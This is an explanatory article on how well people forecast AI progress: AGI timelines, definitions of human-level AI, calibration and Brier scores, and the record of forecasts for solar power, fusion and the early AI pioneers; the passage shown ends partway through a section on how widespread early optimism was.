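# Can people anticipate the pace of AI development? The record of AI forecasts and why forecasting is hard

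## What would it mean to anticipate the pace of AI?

AI forecasting means predicting what artificial intelligence systems will be able to do, when, and what will follow from it. Researchers have made such predictions since the field began in the 1950s, mostly about when machines would match people. Few early predictions included a definition or a probability. Since about 2016, forecasters have more often given criteria, dates and probabilities that other people can check.

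Forecasts of AI progress disagree by decades. The usual target is artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely a system as capable as a person across the whole range of mental work. In October 2026, Demis Hassabis, whose laboratory became Google DeepMind, expected AGI within two to three years, according to the Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026). That spring, the median forecast from an expert panel was 2050, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Part of the gap comes from disagreement about how fast the technology is moving. The rest arises because people use "AGI" to mean different things, and because a single confident date is hard to compare with a forecast that spreads probability over many years.

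### Capability, use and consequences

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review that language models drafted and RAND Corporation researchers checked, distinguishes three events that "the arrival of AGI" can refer to. A capability exists once some system has it, probably inside the company that built it. Deployment comes when people use that capability in widespread products and workflows. Transformation begins when the effects show up in productivity, jobs or national security. Computer scientists usually forecast capability and economists usually forecast transformation, so a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on work until 2045 may both be right.

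The time between these events has varied. Electrification took two to four decades to raise productivity across American manufacturing, whereas ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch. But the comparison is uneven, because signing up for a website is a much smaller change than rebuilding a factory.

Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and answers questions on the same expert panel, has publicly assessed his own forecasts. In August 2025 he forecast that AI systems would score 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 on FrontierMath, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) made of very hard mathematics problems. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reports that they reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. His forecast of AI use was more accurate. People were doing 5.7% of work tasks with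 AI help at the end of 2025, which was more than the 4% that most forecasters had expected but within Todd's range. He also correctly expected most of the economy to carry on much as normal for a while. A reader who judged him on GDP alone would think him an excellent forecaster of AI and miss that his mathematics forecast was more than three years too slow.

Forecasts can also err in the opposite direction. Predictions from December 2024 on the AI blog Planned Obsolescence, made for the end of 2025, proved somewhat too high on benchmark scores and much too low on AI companies' revenue, a measure of use. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) gathered forecasts for the same year from 421 people. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, their combined forecast was about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue and too high on how much the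 public would care. In this short record, accuracy on one target has been a poor guide to accuracy on another.

### Odds and medians

A useful forecast spreads probability over a range of dates. Since 2020, Metaculus, a website that combines the predictions of many volunteers, has run a question on when "weakly general" AI will arrive. In a mid-2025 copy of the question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested* (2020), the crowd gave a 25% chance of arrival by 28 December 2025, 50% by 2 May 2027 and 75% by 9 May 2030. The middle date is the median forecast, meaning that the crowd thought arrival was as likely after it as before it. A headline reading "AI by 2027" would omit most of this, including the 25% chance that the system would not arrive by 9 May 2030. The dates are also unevenly spaced, with 16 months between the first two and 36 between the last two, because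 the system cannot arrive before the forecast is made but can be delayed indefinitely.

Survey researchers build such spreads from a few points. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked each participant for three pairs of year and probability, fitted a smooth curve to each participant's answers, and averaged the curves. Company leaders tend to give only one point. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65%, according to the business magazine Inc. Russia. His median must therefore have moved earlier than 2028, but one number isn't enough to tell how much earlier.

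The panel's median date of 2050 for AGI assumes that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The Forecasting Research Institute first asked how likely that was, and the median answer was 80%. On that assumption, the experts gave a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying these chances by 80% gives roughly a 40% chance by 2050 and an even chance by the later 2050s, most of a decade after the headline date. This calculation is crude, because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people.

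### Dates and levels

"When will X happen?" and "How high will Y be on date Z?" differ greatly in how soon anyone can score the answers, though they seem like two ways to learn the same thing.

The same panel answered one question of each kind in April and May 2026. Both concerned an AI system's time horizon, which the research group METR measures. It is the length of task the system completes at a stated success rate, counted as the time a skilled human would need. Asked for the longest horizon at 80% success by the end of 2026, the median expert said 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster (a person with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts) said 3.5. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes, so within three weeks the panellists learned that their forecasts were probably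 too low. Asked when a system would reach eight hours, experts said 2030 and superforecasters 2028, which can't be checked yet.

A question about what level AI will reach by a given date closes on that date, but a question about when AI will reach a given level can stay open until it does. Metaculus's question about when weakly general AI will arrive could stay open until 1 January 2200. Some evidence arrives sooner, such as December 2025 passing without such a system, but that is only weak evidence against a forecast that gave it a one-in-four chance of arriving by then.

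A forecast with a near date is still hard to grade if its target is undefined. The State of AI Report, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, has graded 69 of its own one-year forecasts since 2018, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. The last prediction in the 2026 edition is "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, points out that the prediction has no definition, so nobody will know in a year how to grade it.

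Questions about levels have their own drawback in that they are narrow. A forecaster can predict a benchmark score to the nearest percentage point and still have little idea when a machine could run an office.

### Calibration and the Brier score

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. About eight in ten of the events a forecaster calls 80% likely should happen, so judging calibration takes many forecasts. The Brier score can be calculated from fewer. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

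Suppose a forecaster gives three events probabilities of 80%, 60% and 10%, and only the first happens. The forecasts are off by 0.2, 0.6 and 0.1, and the squares of these errors, 0.04, 0.36 and 0.01, average 0.14. A second forecaster who says 100%, 100% and 0% is exactly right about two of the three events but scores 0.33, because squaring penalizes confident mistakes heavily. That is worse than the 0.25 she would have scored by saying 50% for every event.

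Good calibration alone does not earn a good score. If three in ten events of some kind happen, a forecaster who says 30% every time is perfectly calibrated but scores 0.21, hardly better than the 0.25 for always saying 50%, because he cannot tell which three will happen. For forecasts of levels, we can count how often the result lands inside the forecaster's stated range. Todd found that three of his five results landed inside his ranges and that his other two forecasts were much too slow. Five results are too few to show whether his ranges were too narrow, though two misses in the same direction hint at a bias.

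### What counts as human-level AI

Hassabis defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. He proposes an "Einstein Test", in which a system trained on what people knew in 1911 would have to work out general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915, though very few humans would pass. Sarma and colleagues collect eight definitions, including a system that can automate nearly all AI research and one that changes society as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Another definition is based on tests that psychologists devised for people. By that measure, GPT-4 is 27% of the way to AGI and GPT-5 is 57%.

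Surveys and question sites have to be more exact. Metaculus lists its tests for weakly general AI in a question originally titled *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested*. It also runs a stricter question, which a prediction market has copied as *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested*.

| Target | Who uses it | What a system has to do |
|---|---|---|
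| High-level machine intelligence | Grace and colleagues | Do every task, unaided, better and more cheaply than human workers |
| Full automation of labour | Grace and colleagues | Do every occupation, unaided, better and more cheaply than human workers |
| AGI | Forecasting Research Institute | Be on sale; beat the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation; cost at most five times as much as human labour |
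| Weakly general AI | Metaculus | Pass a Turing test (be mistaken for a person in conversation); score 90% on a test of common-sense language; reach the 75th percentile in SAT mathematics; explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play |
| General AI | Metaculus' stricter question | Pass a two-hour Turing test with hostile questioning; show broad expertise; assemble a model car by robot |

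Grace and colleagues' definition covers physical as well as mental work and limits how much the system can cost. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition leaves out physical work, so a system could meet it without being able to wire a house. However, it compares the system with strong professionals instead of average ones. A system could pass all four tests for weakly general AI and still be of no use in most jobs.

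Surveys have used the same term for different targets. In an earlier survey quoted by Sarma and colleagues, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom used "high-level machine intelligence" for a machine that can do most professions as well as a typical human. That is a far lower bar than Grace and colleagues' definition, which requires machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Grace and colleagues also asked about two nearly equivalent targets, since an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, but the median forecasts were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. Both questions included the instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption". The researchers do not know what explains the gap, but they suspect, among other things, that some participants thought about adoption anyway.

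Under a looser definition, the date for AGI can fall in the past. In an online poll of 103 researchers in October 2026, 22.3% said that AGI already exists, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). The pollsters defined AGI as handling a wide range of intellectual tasks, including unfamiliar ones, at least as well as a well-trained person. But definitions do not explain all the disagreement, as Sarma and colleagues find that people in the same organisation, with the same data and the same definition, still reach very different dates. In its strictest common sense, "human-level AI" is close to Grace and colleagues' first target, which is AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as human workers. "AGI" has no settled definition, so a date for it means little unless the definition is also given.

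### Five ways of forecasting

The review by Sarma and colleagues covers five broad approaches. Surveys collect AI researchers' estimates of how likely a milestone is; these researchers know the technology but have no track record of predicting it. Panels and question sites pool the answers of many forecasters, some with measured track records, and can check accuracy on questions that resolve soon. Trend extrapolation takes a regularly measured quantity, such as benchmark scores or the computing power used in training, and assumes its trend will continue. Computing-power models estimate how much computation human-level AI would need, often by comparison with the brain, and when developers could afford it, although estimates for the brain differ by orders of magnitude. Scenarios describe one possible future in detail, as *AI 2027* did in 2025, to show how a series of developments might fit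 together.

### Why distant forecasts give so little feedback

Weather forecasters improve because they learn the next day whether it rained. A panellist whose median forecast for AGI is 2050 may wait 25 years for a single result. Even then, one result cannot show whether anyone's probabilities were well calibrated, because well-calibrated 50% forecasts should fail half the time.

Checking a long-range forecast partway through can reveal little about whether to trust the rest of it. Grace and colleagues' combined forecast gave a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2027. A sceptic might have said 1%. If no such system exists by the end of 2027, the survey will have given that outcome a 90% probability and the sceptic 99%. An observer who began evenly split between them should then favour the sceptic by only about 52 to 48, which is almost no help in deciding which of them to trust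 on 2047.

Between 2022 and 2023, the survey median for high-level machine intelligence moved from 2060 to 2047, but participants were reacting to news, and no forecast of that milestone could yet be checked against the outcome. A good record on near-term questions can't simply replace that check because, as Sarma and colleagues warn, a forecaster can be well calibrated on next year's test scores and badly calibrated on a vague event decades away. They see no empirical basis for deciding how much weight to give researchers, who know the field, relative to superforecasters, who are skilled at forecasting. They recommend more tournaments on intermediate milestones, which would at least let forecasters see whether their predictions are running early or late while they can still revise them.

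## How well have other technologies been forecast?

Most long-range AI forecasts are too recent to score, but forecasts of older technologies can be checked against decades of results. Their accuracy gives a standard for judging AI forecasts. A ten-year forecast that is off by a factor of two would be very poor in astronomy but better than usual for the price of solar panels.

### How large an error to expect

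Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, measured how far off simple forecasts of technology costs usually are. They collected yearly costs for 66 technologies, from transistors to Japanese beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. For each one, they picked a past year and forecast later costs using only the six years of data ending in that year. Repeating this for every possible starting year gave them 6,391 forecasts reaching up to 20 years ahead.

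Their method generalises Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. It treats the cost of a technology as a random walk with drift, in which the logarithm of the cost changes each year by a fixed amount, the drift, plus a random shock. (Logarithms turn equal percentage changes into equal steps.) The shocks have lasting effects. If a new factory makes solar panels unusually cheap one year, the next year's change starts from that lower price, and the price has no tendency to return to the old trend line.

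The forecaster averages the yearly changes over the past m years and assumes that this average will continue. The forecast can then go wrong in two ways. New shocks accumulate, and if their yearly standard deviation (the volatility) is K, they add K²τ to the variance of the error after τ years. The forecaster also misjudges the drift, because an average of m noisy changes has a variance of K²/m. That mistake repeats every year, so it adds K²τ²/m. The total is

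variance of the forecast error = K²(τ + τ²/m)

With ten years of data, the bracket for a two-year forecast is 2 + 4/10 = 2.4, and the typical error, the square root of the variance, is about 1.5K. For a ten-year forecast, the bracket is 10 + 100/10 = 20 and the typical error is about 4.5K. More history can't remove all of this error. A forecaster who knew the drift exactly would still typically miss by about 3.2K after ten years, because nobody can know the future shocks.

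The actual squared errors averaged about twice what this formula gives, because shocks come in runs, with good years tending to follow good years. Farmer and Lafond matched the errors by letting 63% of each year's shock carry over into the next year's change. They chose 63% to fit the errors, so the match is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be, and averaging estimates from individual technologies gave only 25%. But the single value of 63% fit the errors at nearly all horizons from one to 20 years, which was not guaranteed.

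The table applies both versions to a forecaster with ten years of data. The last column uses K = 0.15, the volatility of solar module prices.

| Years ahead | Typical error, independent shocks | Typical error, shocks in runs | The same for solar prices (shocks in runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0K | 1.0K | Wrong by a factor of 1.2 |
| 2 | 1.5K | 1.9K | 1.3 |
| 5 | 2.7K | 3.6K | 1.7 |
| 10 | 4.5K | 5.9K | 2.4 |
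| 20 | 7.7K | 10.4K | 4.7 |

These figures assume that the forecaster knows K. If the forecaster instead estimates K from m = 10 yearly changes, the expected squared error, measured relative to that estimate, is larger by a factor of (m − 1)/(m − 3), or about 1.3.

Dividing a forecast's error by the yearly rate of improvement converts it into years of progress. The typical error in a ten-year forecast is about three years of progress for transistors and about nine for solar modules, which improved about a fifth as fast. Farmer and Lafond found that faster-improving technologies also tend to be more volatile, with volatility (K) around three quarters of the yearly rate of improvement. At that ratio, a typical ten-year forecast of a fast-improving technology is off by four or five years of progress, and a typical five-year forecast by nearly three.

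Todd's forecast of FrontierMath scores for 2030 was more than three years too slow, which by this standard is a slightly larger error than usual. The comparison is rough, because a test score can't rise above 100% and the benchmark had far less than ten years of history.

The standard may also overstate how well technologies can be forecast. Farmer and Lafond picked their 53 technologies by looking at the whole record, so they already knew which ones had improved. The 13 they dropped included nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. A forecaster in the 1960s would not have known to leave it out. In forecasts more than 11 years ahead, there was also some sign that progress was slower than the trend implied.

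Using production data has not clearly made cost forecasts more accurate. Wright's law predicts cost from the total number of units ever made instead of from a time trend. According to *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), forecasts from the two methods usually miss in the same direction and by similar amounts.

### Did the predicted technologies arrive?

Many long-range forecasts predict an invention rather than a price, so someone has to judge whether it arrived. In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) had ten senior scientists employed by the US Army judge 81 forecasts about the year 2020. The forecasts came from five 1990s sources, including a think-tank report, a news magazine article and a novel by an Army intelligence officer. A forecast counted as right if, anywhere in the developed world,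 a prototype had passed its qualifying tests, the technology was on sale, or someone was using it, even experimentally. Judges could give partial credit.

The forecasts scored 0.76 out of 1 on average. Those about sensing, communications and computing averaged 0.87, compared with 0.65 for weapons, armour and vehicles. Kott and Perconti calculated that this gap was unlikely to be due to chance.

The study's score of 0.76 is hard to interpret for several reasons. The judges worked in 2018, two years before the deadline, which if anything lowered the score. Kott and Perconti rewrote "X is possible if research on Z succeeds" as "X will be available", which removed the forecasters' doubts, so nobody can check how well calibrated the forecasters were. Kott and Perconti also did not count important technologies that the forecasters had failed to predict, which they describe as perhaps the study's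 most serious limitation. They had no simple baseline forecast for comparison, so a high score could reflect skill or easy questions.

Another study, by Fye and colleagues in 2013, found much lower success rates. As Kott and Perconti summarise it, about 38% of technology forecasts succeeded at horizons of up to ten years, and only 14% at longer ones. Much of the difference may come from the scoring rule. Fye and colleagues required the event to happen within 30% of the forecast's length from the predicted year. Suppose someone in 1996 predicted a robot scout vehicle for 2020, and the first one appeared in 2005. Kott and Perconti would count a success because the vehicle existed by 2020. Fye and colleagues would count a failure because it came 15 years early, and their rule allowed about seven. Forecasters may be fairly good at predicting which technologies will arrive but poor at predicting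 when.

Kott and Perconti cite two smaller studies with results closer to their own. Of 18 predictions about mental health care made in 1981, 13 were right 30 years later, though someone flipping a coin would do at least as well about one time in 20. Richard Albright scored forecasts made in 1967 for the year 2000 and found about 80% correct in computing and communications but less than half correct in other fields. He suggested that computing and communications were easier to forecast because their costs were already falling steadily in 1967.

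In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) reviewed past forecasting exercises for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) to find out how far to trust forecasts of ten years or more. He concluded that he could learn little from those exercises. Some forecasts were precise enough to check, such as one from 1980 that the world would have 6.35 billion people in 2000. Others were too vague, such as one from 1964 that there would be "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. Muehlhauser asks whether a machine that could pass IQ tests and do nothing else would count.

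Even the precise forecasts usually came without probabilities, so their calibration can't be checked. Muehlhauser also found that organisers rarely planned to check the results, which gave forecasters little reason to try hard. He commissioned a new study from the team that produced Fye's study, and its results were hard to learn from for some of the same reasons.

The best-designed evidence Muehlhauser found came from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose forecasters answered carefully worded questions, mostly about politics and economics. Their accuracy fell towards chance at around five years, though by less than Muehlhauser had expected. Tetlock had asked about horizons of up to 25 years, but few of the ten-year forecasts had come due when he published in 2005. Muehlhauser's review therefore leaves open whether long-range forecasting works, but it weakens any claim that 76% or 14% is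 the general success rate.

### Solar power: too low, year after year

The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, publishes the *World Energy Outlook*, which governments and companies use for planning. Its outlooks from 2002 to 2010 projected that the world would add between 1 and 5 gigawatts of solar capacity in 2015, but the world added about 50, according to Unearthed's *Why does the IEA keep getting renewables wrong?* (2017). Unearthed belongs to the campaign group Greenpeace, but the trade publication pv magazine describes the same pattern in *IEA's World Energy Outlook systemically underestimates solar PV development* (2025), which reports that even the IEA's most optimistic scenarios since 1993 vastly underestimated the growth of renewables, especially solar.

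The agency made this error by assuming that yearly installations would stay about the same. *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* describes a well-known graph by the Dutch researcher Auke Hoekstra, which plots the agency's main projections against what happened. Each edition started from the latest figure and projected a nearly flat line. Installations kept growing, so the next edition started higher and went flat again. In 2018 the main scenario even had yearly additions falling until 2035, according to pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018).

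If the method had been sound and random shocks had caused the errors, some projections would have been too high. Successive outlooks cover many of the same years, so the 15 low projections are not 15 independent failures. But the agency could see the early misses when it prepared the later outlooks, and it still used the same shape of curve.

The IEA has a partial defence. It publishes scenarios based on assumptions about government policy, and these can be useful without being its best guesses. Solar power also depended heavily on subsidies that governments could cut. When the agency raised its forecast in 2021, it said that more Chinese projects than expected were going ahead without subsidies, according to Carbon Brief's *‘Exceptional new normal’*. Commercial forecasters, who do sell best guesses, were also too low, though by much less. In 2019 the consultancy Wood Mackenzie expected yearly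 installations to level off at 120 to 125 gigawatts through 2024, but they reached about 135 gigawatts within two years, PV Tech reported.

The agency kept underestimating solar growth after its earlier underestimates had become well known. Its 2022 scenario for reaching net-zero emissions had solar additions peaking at 657 gigawatts a year in 2040, but the world already installed 593 gigawatts in 2024, according to pv magazine.

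The price of solar modules was fairly predictable. It had fallen by about 10% a year since 1980, and in 2015 Farmer and Lafond forecast that it would probably keep falling, with about a 5% chance that modules would cost more in 2030 than in 2013. They thought production was more likely than cost to depart from its exponential trend. Price and production were not equally easy to forecast, and the same was true of AI benchmark scores and AI revenue in 2025.

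### Fusion: always decades away

Fusion power, which would generate electricity by joining light atomic nuclei, has by contrast taken longer than forecast. In February 1968 the physicist David J. Rose said that full-scale development could begin within five years and that fusion might reach the power grid 20 to 30 years later, according to Science News' *50 years on, nuclear fusion still hasn’t delivered clean energy*. That meant the 1990s or soon after. In 2022 most fusion companies did not expect to power any grid until the 2030s at the earliest.

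In *Fusion power's future*, Turchi (2022) recalls from 60 years around the field that a fusion reactor was said to be 10 years away when the research programmes were 10 years old, 20 years away when they were 20, and 30 years away when they were 30.

Takeda, Keeley and Managi (2023), in *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?*, tried to test the old joke that fusion is always 30 years away. They collected 45 publications from 1985 to 2022 that estimated how long fusion would take, and fitted a curve to the estimates. The table shows the curve's waiting time for a first plant that supplies a grid, and the arrival date it implies.

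| Year of estimate | Years away | Implied arrival |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 19.3 | 2011 |
| 2002 | 28.3 | 2030 |
| 2012 | 27.8 | 2040 |
| 2022 | 17.8 | 2040 |

Between 1992 and 2012 the expected arrival of fusion power moved back by 29 years, and then it stopped moving. Takeda and colleagues take this as a sign that fusion is at last getting closer, and they may be right, but their data are weak. Several of their 45 entries come from papers repeating the joke about fusion's delays. For example, they counted a paper that mentioned the "always 50 years away" syndrome as an estimate of 50 years. Their straight-line trends, which show waiting times shrinking since 1985, are not statistically significant, though their curved ones are. The recent estimates also include hopeful ones from private companies, which need to attract investors.

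Farmer and Lafond's method could not have produced a forecast for fusion electricity, which has no price history because no one has ever sold any. Each predicted date depended on someone's judgement of how long unsolved problems would take to solve, and the people best placed to judge were often asking for money to work on them.

### Rutherford and the chain reaction

On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told the British Association for the Advancement of Science that anyone who looked to the transformation of atoms for a source of power "was talking moonshine". *Advent calendar #23* (2011), a post on the physics blog Backreaction, quotes the report in *The Times*. The physicist Leo Szilard read about the speech in London and thought of the nuclear chain reaction, in which each split nucleus releases neutrons that split others. The American Nuclear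 Society's *Anniversary* dates the idea to 12 September, the day the report appeared, although historians dispute the exact timing. The first working chain reaction took place on 2 December 1942, just over nine years after Rutherford's speech.

Rutherford's mistake was smaller than the story suggests. He was talking about firing protons at atoms, and even fast protons hit a nucleus only about once in a million tries. Albert Einstein and Niels Bohr also doubted that anyone would soon get useful power that way, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. They were right about proton beams. In some accounts of the speech, Rutherford limited his claim to the means and knowledge of the day. The historian John Jenkin argues that Rutherford privately suspected neutrons might work and played the idea down because he feared a terrible weapon.

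Szilard did not have a working plan in 1933 either. He needed an element that gave off two neutrons for each one it absorbed, and he did not know of any. His 1934 patent application relied partly on particles that nobody had observed. Scientists made the discovery he needed in late 1938, when they found that uranium nuclei split, and a working reactor followed only four years later.

A story like this can show that a leading expert, speaking sensibly about the methods he knows, can be overtaken within a decade by one he doesn't know, but not how often that happens. People remember Rutherford's remark because it turned out badly, and nobody keeps a list of the dismissals that proved correct. Muehlhauser complains that most arguments about long-range forecasting consist of such examples, with each side choosing its own. Either side could use this episode, since Szilard had also read a novel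 by H. G. Wells that predicted atomic bombs.

### When technology forecasts do well

Short-term forecasts are more accurate than long-term ones. Farmer and Lafond found that errors grew with each additional year forecast ahead, and Fye and colleagues found that the success rate fell by more than half for forecasts beyond ten years.

Forecasts also improve with more years of data. When Farmer and Lafond raised the number of yearly changes behind each forecast from four to 16, errors shrank by about as much as their model predicted. Short records also make it hard to choose a forecasting method. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (2026) compares several ways of forecasting the cost of installing solar panels and finds no statistically significant difference between them, because costs in different countries move together, so the data contain little independent information.

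Forecasters also need a quantity that people measure the same way every year. The price of solar capacity in dollars per watt meant much the same in 1980 as in 2013. Television sets are harder to compare across years because a modern set does far more than an old one, and "reliable weather forecasts", another promise from 1964, have no unit of measurement.

Finally, the mechanism behind the trend has to stay the same. Some of the technologies Farmer and Lafond studied did change course, but not by enough to spoil the forecasts overall. But their data cover only products that people were already making and selling. A forecaster in 1933 could have learned nothing about uranium from a trend in the energy yield of proton beams. Forecasts of next year's AI benchmark scores meet the conditions on range and measurement, though few benchmarks have a long history. Forecasts of human-level AI in the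 2040s look two decades ahead, the target has no agreed measure, and researchers may still need a method that nobody has found.

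## What did the early predictions of human-level AI get wrong?

Nobody can yet check forecasts that human-level AI will arrive in the 2040s, but people once made similar forecasts for the 1970s, 1980s and 1990s, and the best-known ones were far too early. It is less clear whether most researchers believed them, which affects how much their failure should count against today's forecasts.

### What the pioneers predicted

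In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game, now called the Turing test, in which a questioner tries to tell a hidden machine from a hidden person by their typed answers. He forecast that in about 50 years a computer would play so well that an average questioner would have no more than a 70% chance of choosing correctly after five minutes. No program played that well in 2000. Modern language models roughly meet the standard, according to TechShoulders' web summary of the paper, so Turing was about two decades too early.

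Turing was forecasting a five-minute conversation, which is a much lower bar than human-level AI. Later accounts can hide this difference. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) first describes the forecast correctly, as a 30% pass rate by 2000, but a page later shortens it to a forecast that an AI will pass the Turing test by 2000.

In November 1957 Herbert Simon, who studied organisations and decision-making, told a banquet of operations researchers that there were already machines that could think, learn and create. "In a visible future", he said, they would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind. The talk was joint work with the computer scientist Allen Newell, and they published it as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). Among other things, they predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion (unless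 the rules barred it), computers would compose music that critics found beautiful, and most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs.

In 1968 the best chess programs were still well below master level, according to AGIRecord's *simon-newell-1958*, an entry in an anonymous catalogue of AI predictions. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, about 30 years later than forecast. On the Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* page, one contemporary recalls laughing at the chess forecast because of "knowing too much about chess". The forecast about psychology did not come true either, and psychologists and mathematicians criticized it heavily, according to Gigerenzer and Goldstein.

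Simon's most quoted forecast was that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". People often date it to 1965, but Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, traces it to 1960. Simon went on to say that people would keep the jobs in which machines had the smallest advantage over them, such as rough manual work, operating earth-moving equipment and some face-to-face services. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon meant human-level AI.

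The context may soften Simon's forecast less than Muehlhauser suggests. Simon was applying the economic idea of comparative advantage, which explains why people might keep some jobs even if machines could do all of them. But he may not have expected machines to do every job as cheaply as people, which human-level AI would require. Either way, the forecast was wrong, because in 1980 machines could not do most human work at any price.

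Marvin Minsky, an AI pioneer at MIT, wrote in 1967 that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm". If a generation is 25 to 30 years, his deadline fell in the mid-1990s. By then computers were close to beating the world chess champion, but they could not hold an ordinary conversation. Minsky had been more careful in 1961, when he was 33 and said that machines "may" surpass people in general intelligence within his lifetime. They had not done so when he died in 2016.

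In 1959 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, give or take a factor of 1.5, which meant between 1972 and 1989. This assumed it would happen within a century, which he thought more likely than not. In 1962 he named 1978, and in 1970 he named 1994, give or take ten years. Between 1959 and 1970, his central estimate had moved from 1979 to 1994. No such machine existed by 2004, when his last and widest range ended.

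### The quotation that Minsky denied

The most extreme forecast of the period may not be genuine. In November 1970, *Life* magazine published an article by the journalist Brad Darrach about Shakey, a robot at Stanford. Darrach quoted Minsky as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person would exist in three to eight years and would reach genius level within months after that. Darrach wrote that other researchers thought this a little optimistic and suggested 15 years instead.

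Minsky denied having said it and wrote a long rebuttal, according to the histories of AI that Muehlhauser consulted. In an interview published in 1997, he said Darrach had made up the quotation. Bert Raphael, who had worked on Shakey and spent a lot of time with Darrach, said many of the article's direct quotations were imaginary or completely out of context. Darrach also described the robot hurrying from office to office, though the team had never demonstrated it to him, and he called Alan Turing "Ronald".

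It is unclear whether Minsky was cautious in 1970. He later said that he had shared the view of his colleague John McCarthy, who thought that an intelligent machine might take anywhere from four to 400 years. But the earliest record Muehlhauser could find of Minsky endorsing that range dates from 1981, after the early optimism had failed. The 1967 forecast is in Minsky's own book, so it is better evidence of what he believed.

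### The sceptics' record

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus wrote the best-known early attack on AI, a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation called *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*. Histories of the field disagree about him. Some say he was badly informed and researchers were right to ignore him. Muehlhauser expected to agree, but after reading the report he concluded that Dreyfus had been largely right about the methods of the 1960s, and for roughly the right reasons. He also found that the few researchers who replied often misrepresented what Dreyfus had written.

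Critics of Dreyfus usually cite chess. He reported in 1965 that no program could play even amateur chess, and in 1967 he lost to Mac Hack, a program written at MIT. He replied that he had only been describing the programs of the time. His wording was easy to misunderstand because, as Muehlhauser notes, he often called something impossible for a "digital computer" when he meant a computer following the hand-written rules that researchers then used.

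James Lighthill, a British applied mathematician, reviewed the field for the government in 1973. He argued that programs which worked on small problems failed on realistic ones because the number of possibilities grew too fast. A program that considers 30 options at each step has 900 sequences to examine after two steps and 729 million after six. Based on his report, the government ended support for AI research at all but two British universities. He was right about the years that followed. The historian Daniel Crevier wrote that intelligent machines seemed no closer at the end of the 1970s than ten years before. But in the 1980s, after programs that imitated specialists' decisions had begun to make money, the British government restored the funding.

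Sceptics did worse when they said that a particular task was beyond computers in general. In 1961 the librarian Mortimer Taube argued that translation needs intuition, which a computer cannot have. Muehlhauser found little argument for the claim that computers cannot have intuition, and they now translate everyday text routinely. In 1966 an American advisory committee made the narrower claim that useful machine translation of general scientific text was not "in immediate prospect". This was correct, but the US government responded by cancelling all its funding for translation research.

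A 1969 book by Minsky and Seymour Papert had a similar effect on neural networks, which are programs that learn by adjusting the connections between many simple units. The book proved that very simple networks could not do certain things, but funding for all neural-network research soon dwindled to almost nothing, according to a standard AI textbook that Muehlhauser quotes. Today's leading AI systems are neural networks. As with Rutherford and nuclear power, people wrongly extended a correct judgement about one method to a whole field.

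Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, did better than either side. In 1961 he suggested that recognising patterns and translating languages might need a machine in which groups of components, rather than single ones, performed each function. Neural networks work roughly this way, though they run as software on digital chips. In 1963 he wrote that research on imitating the brain's nerve cells had a long-range future, but he did not expect spectacular results within a decade or two. He also thought machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came. He set no date for them, so his record is good partly because he risked less than Simon did.

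### How widespread was the optimism?

People often say that AI researchers have repeatedly promised too much, and that today's forecasts are therefore probably too early. To test this, Muehlhauser read or skimmed several histories of AI, traced many published predictions to their original sources, and asked what he would have believed at the time.

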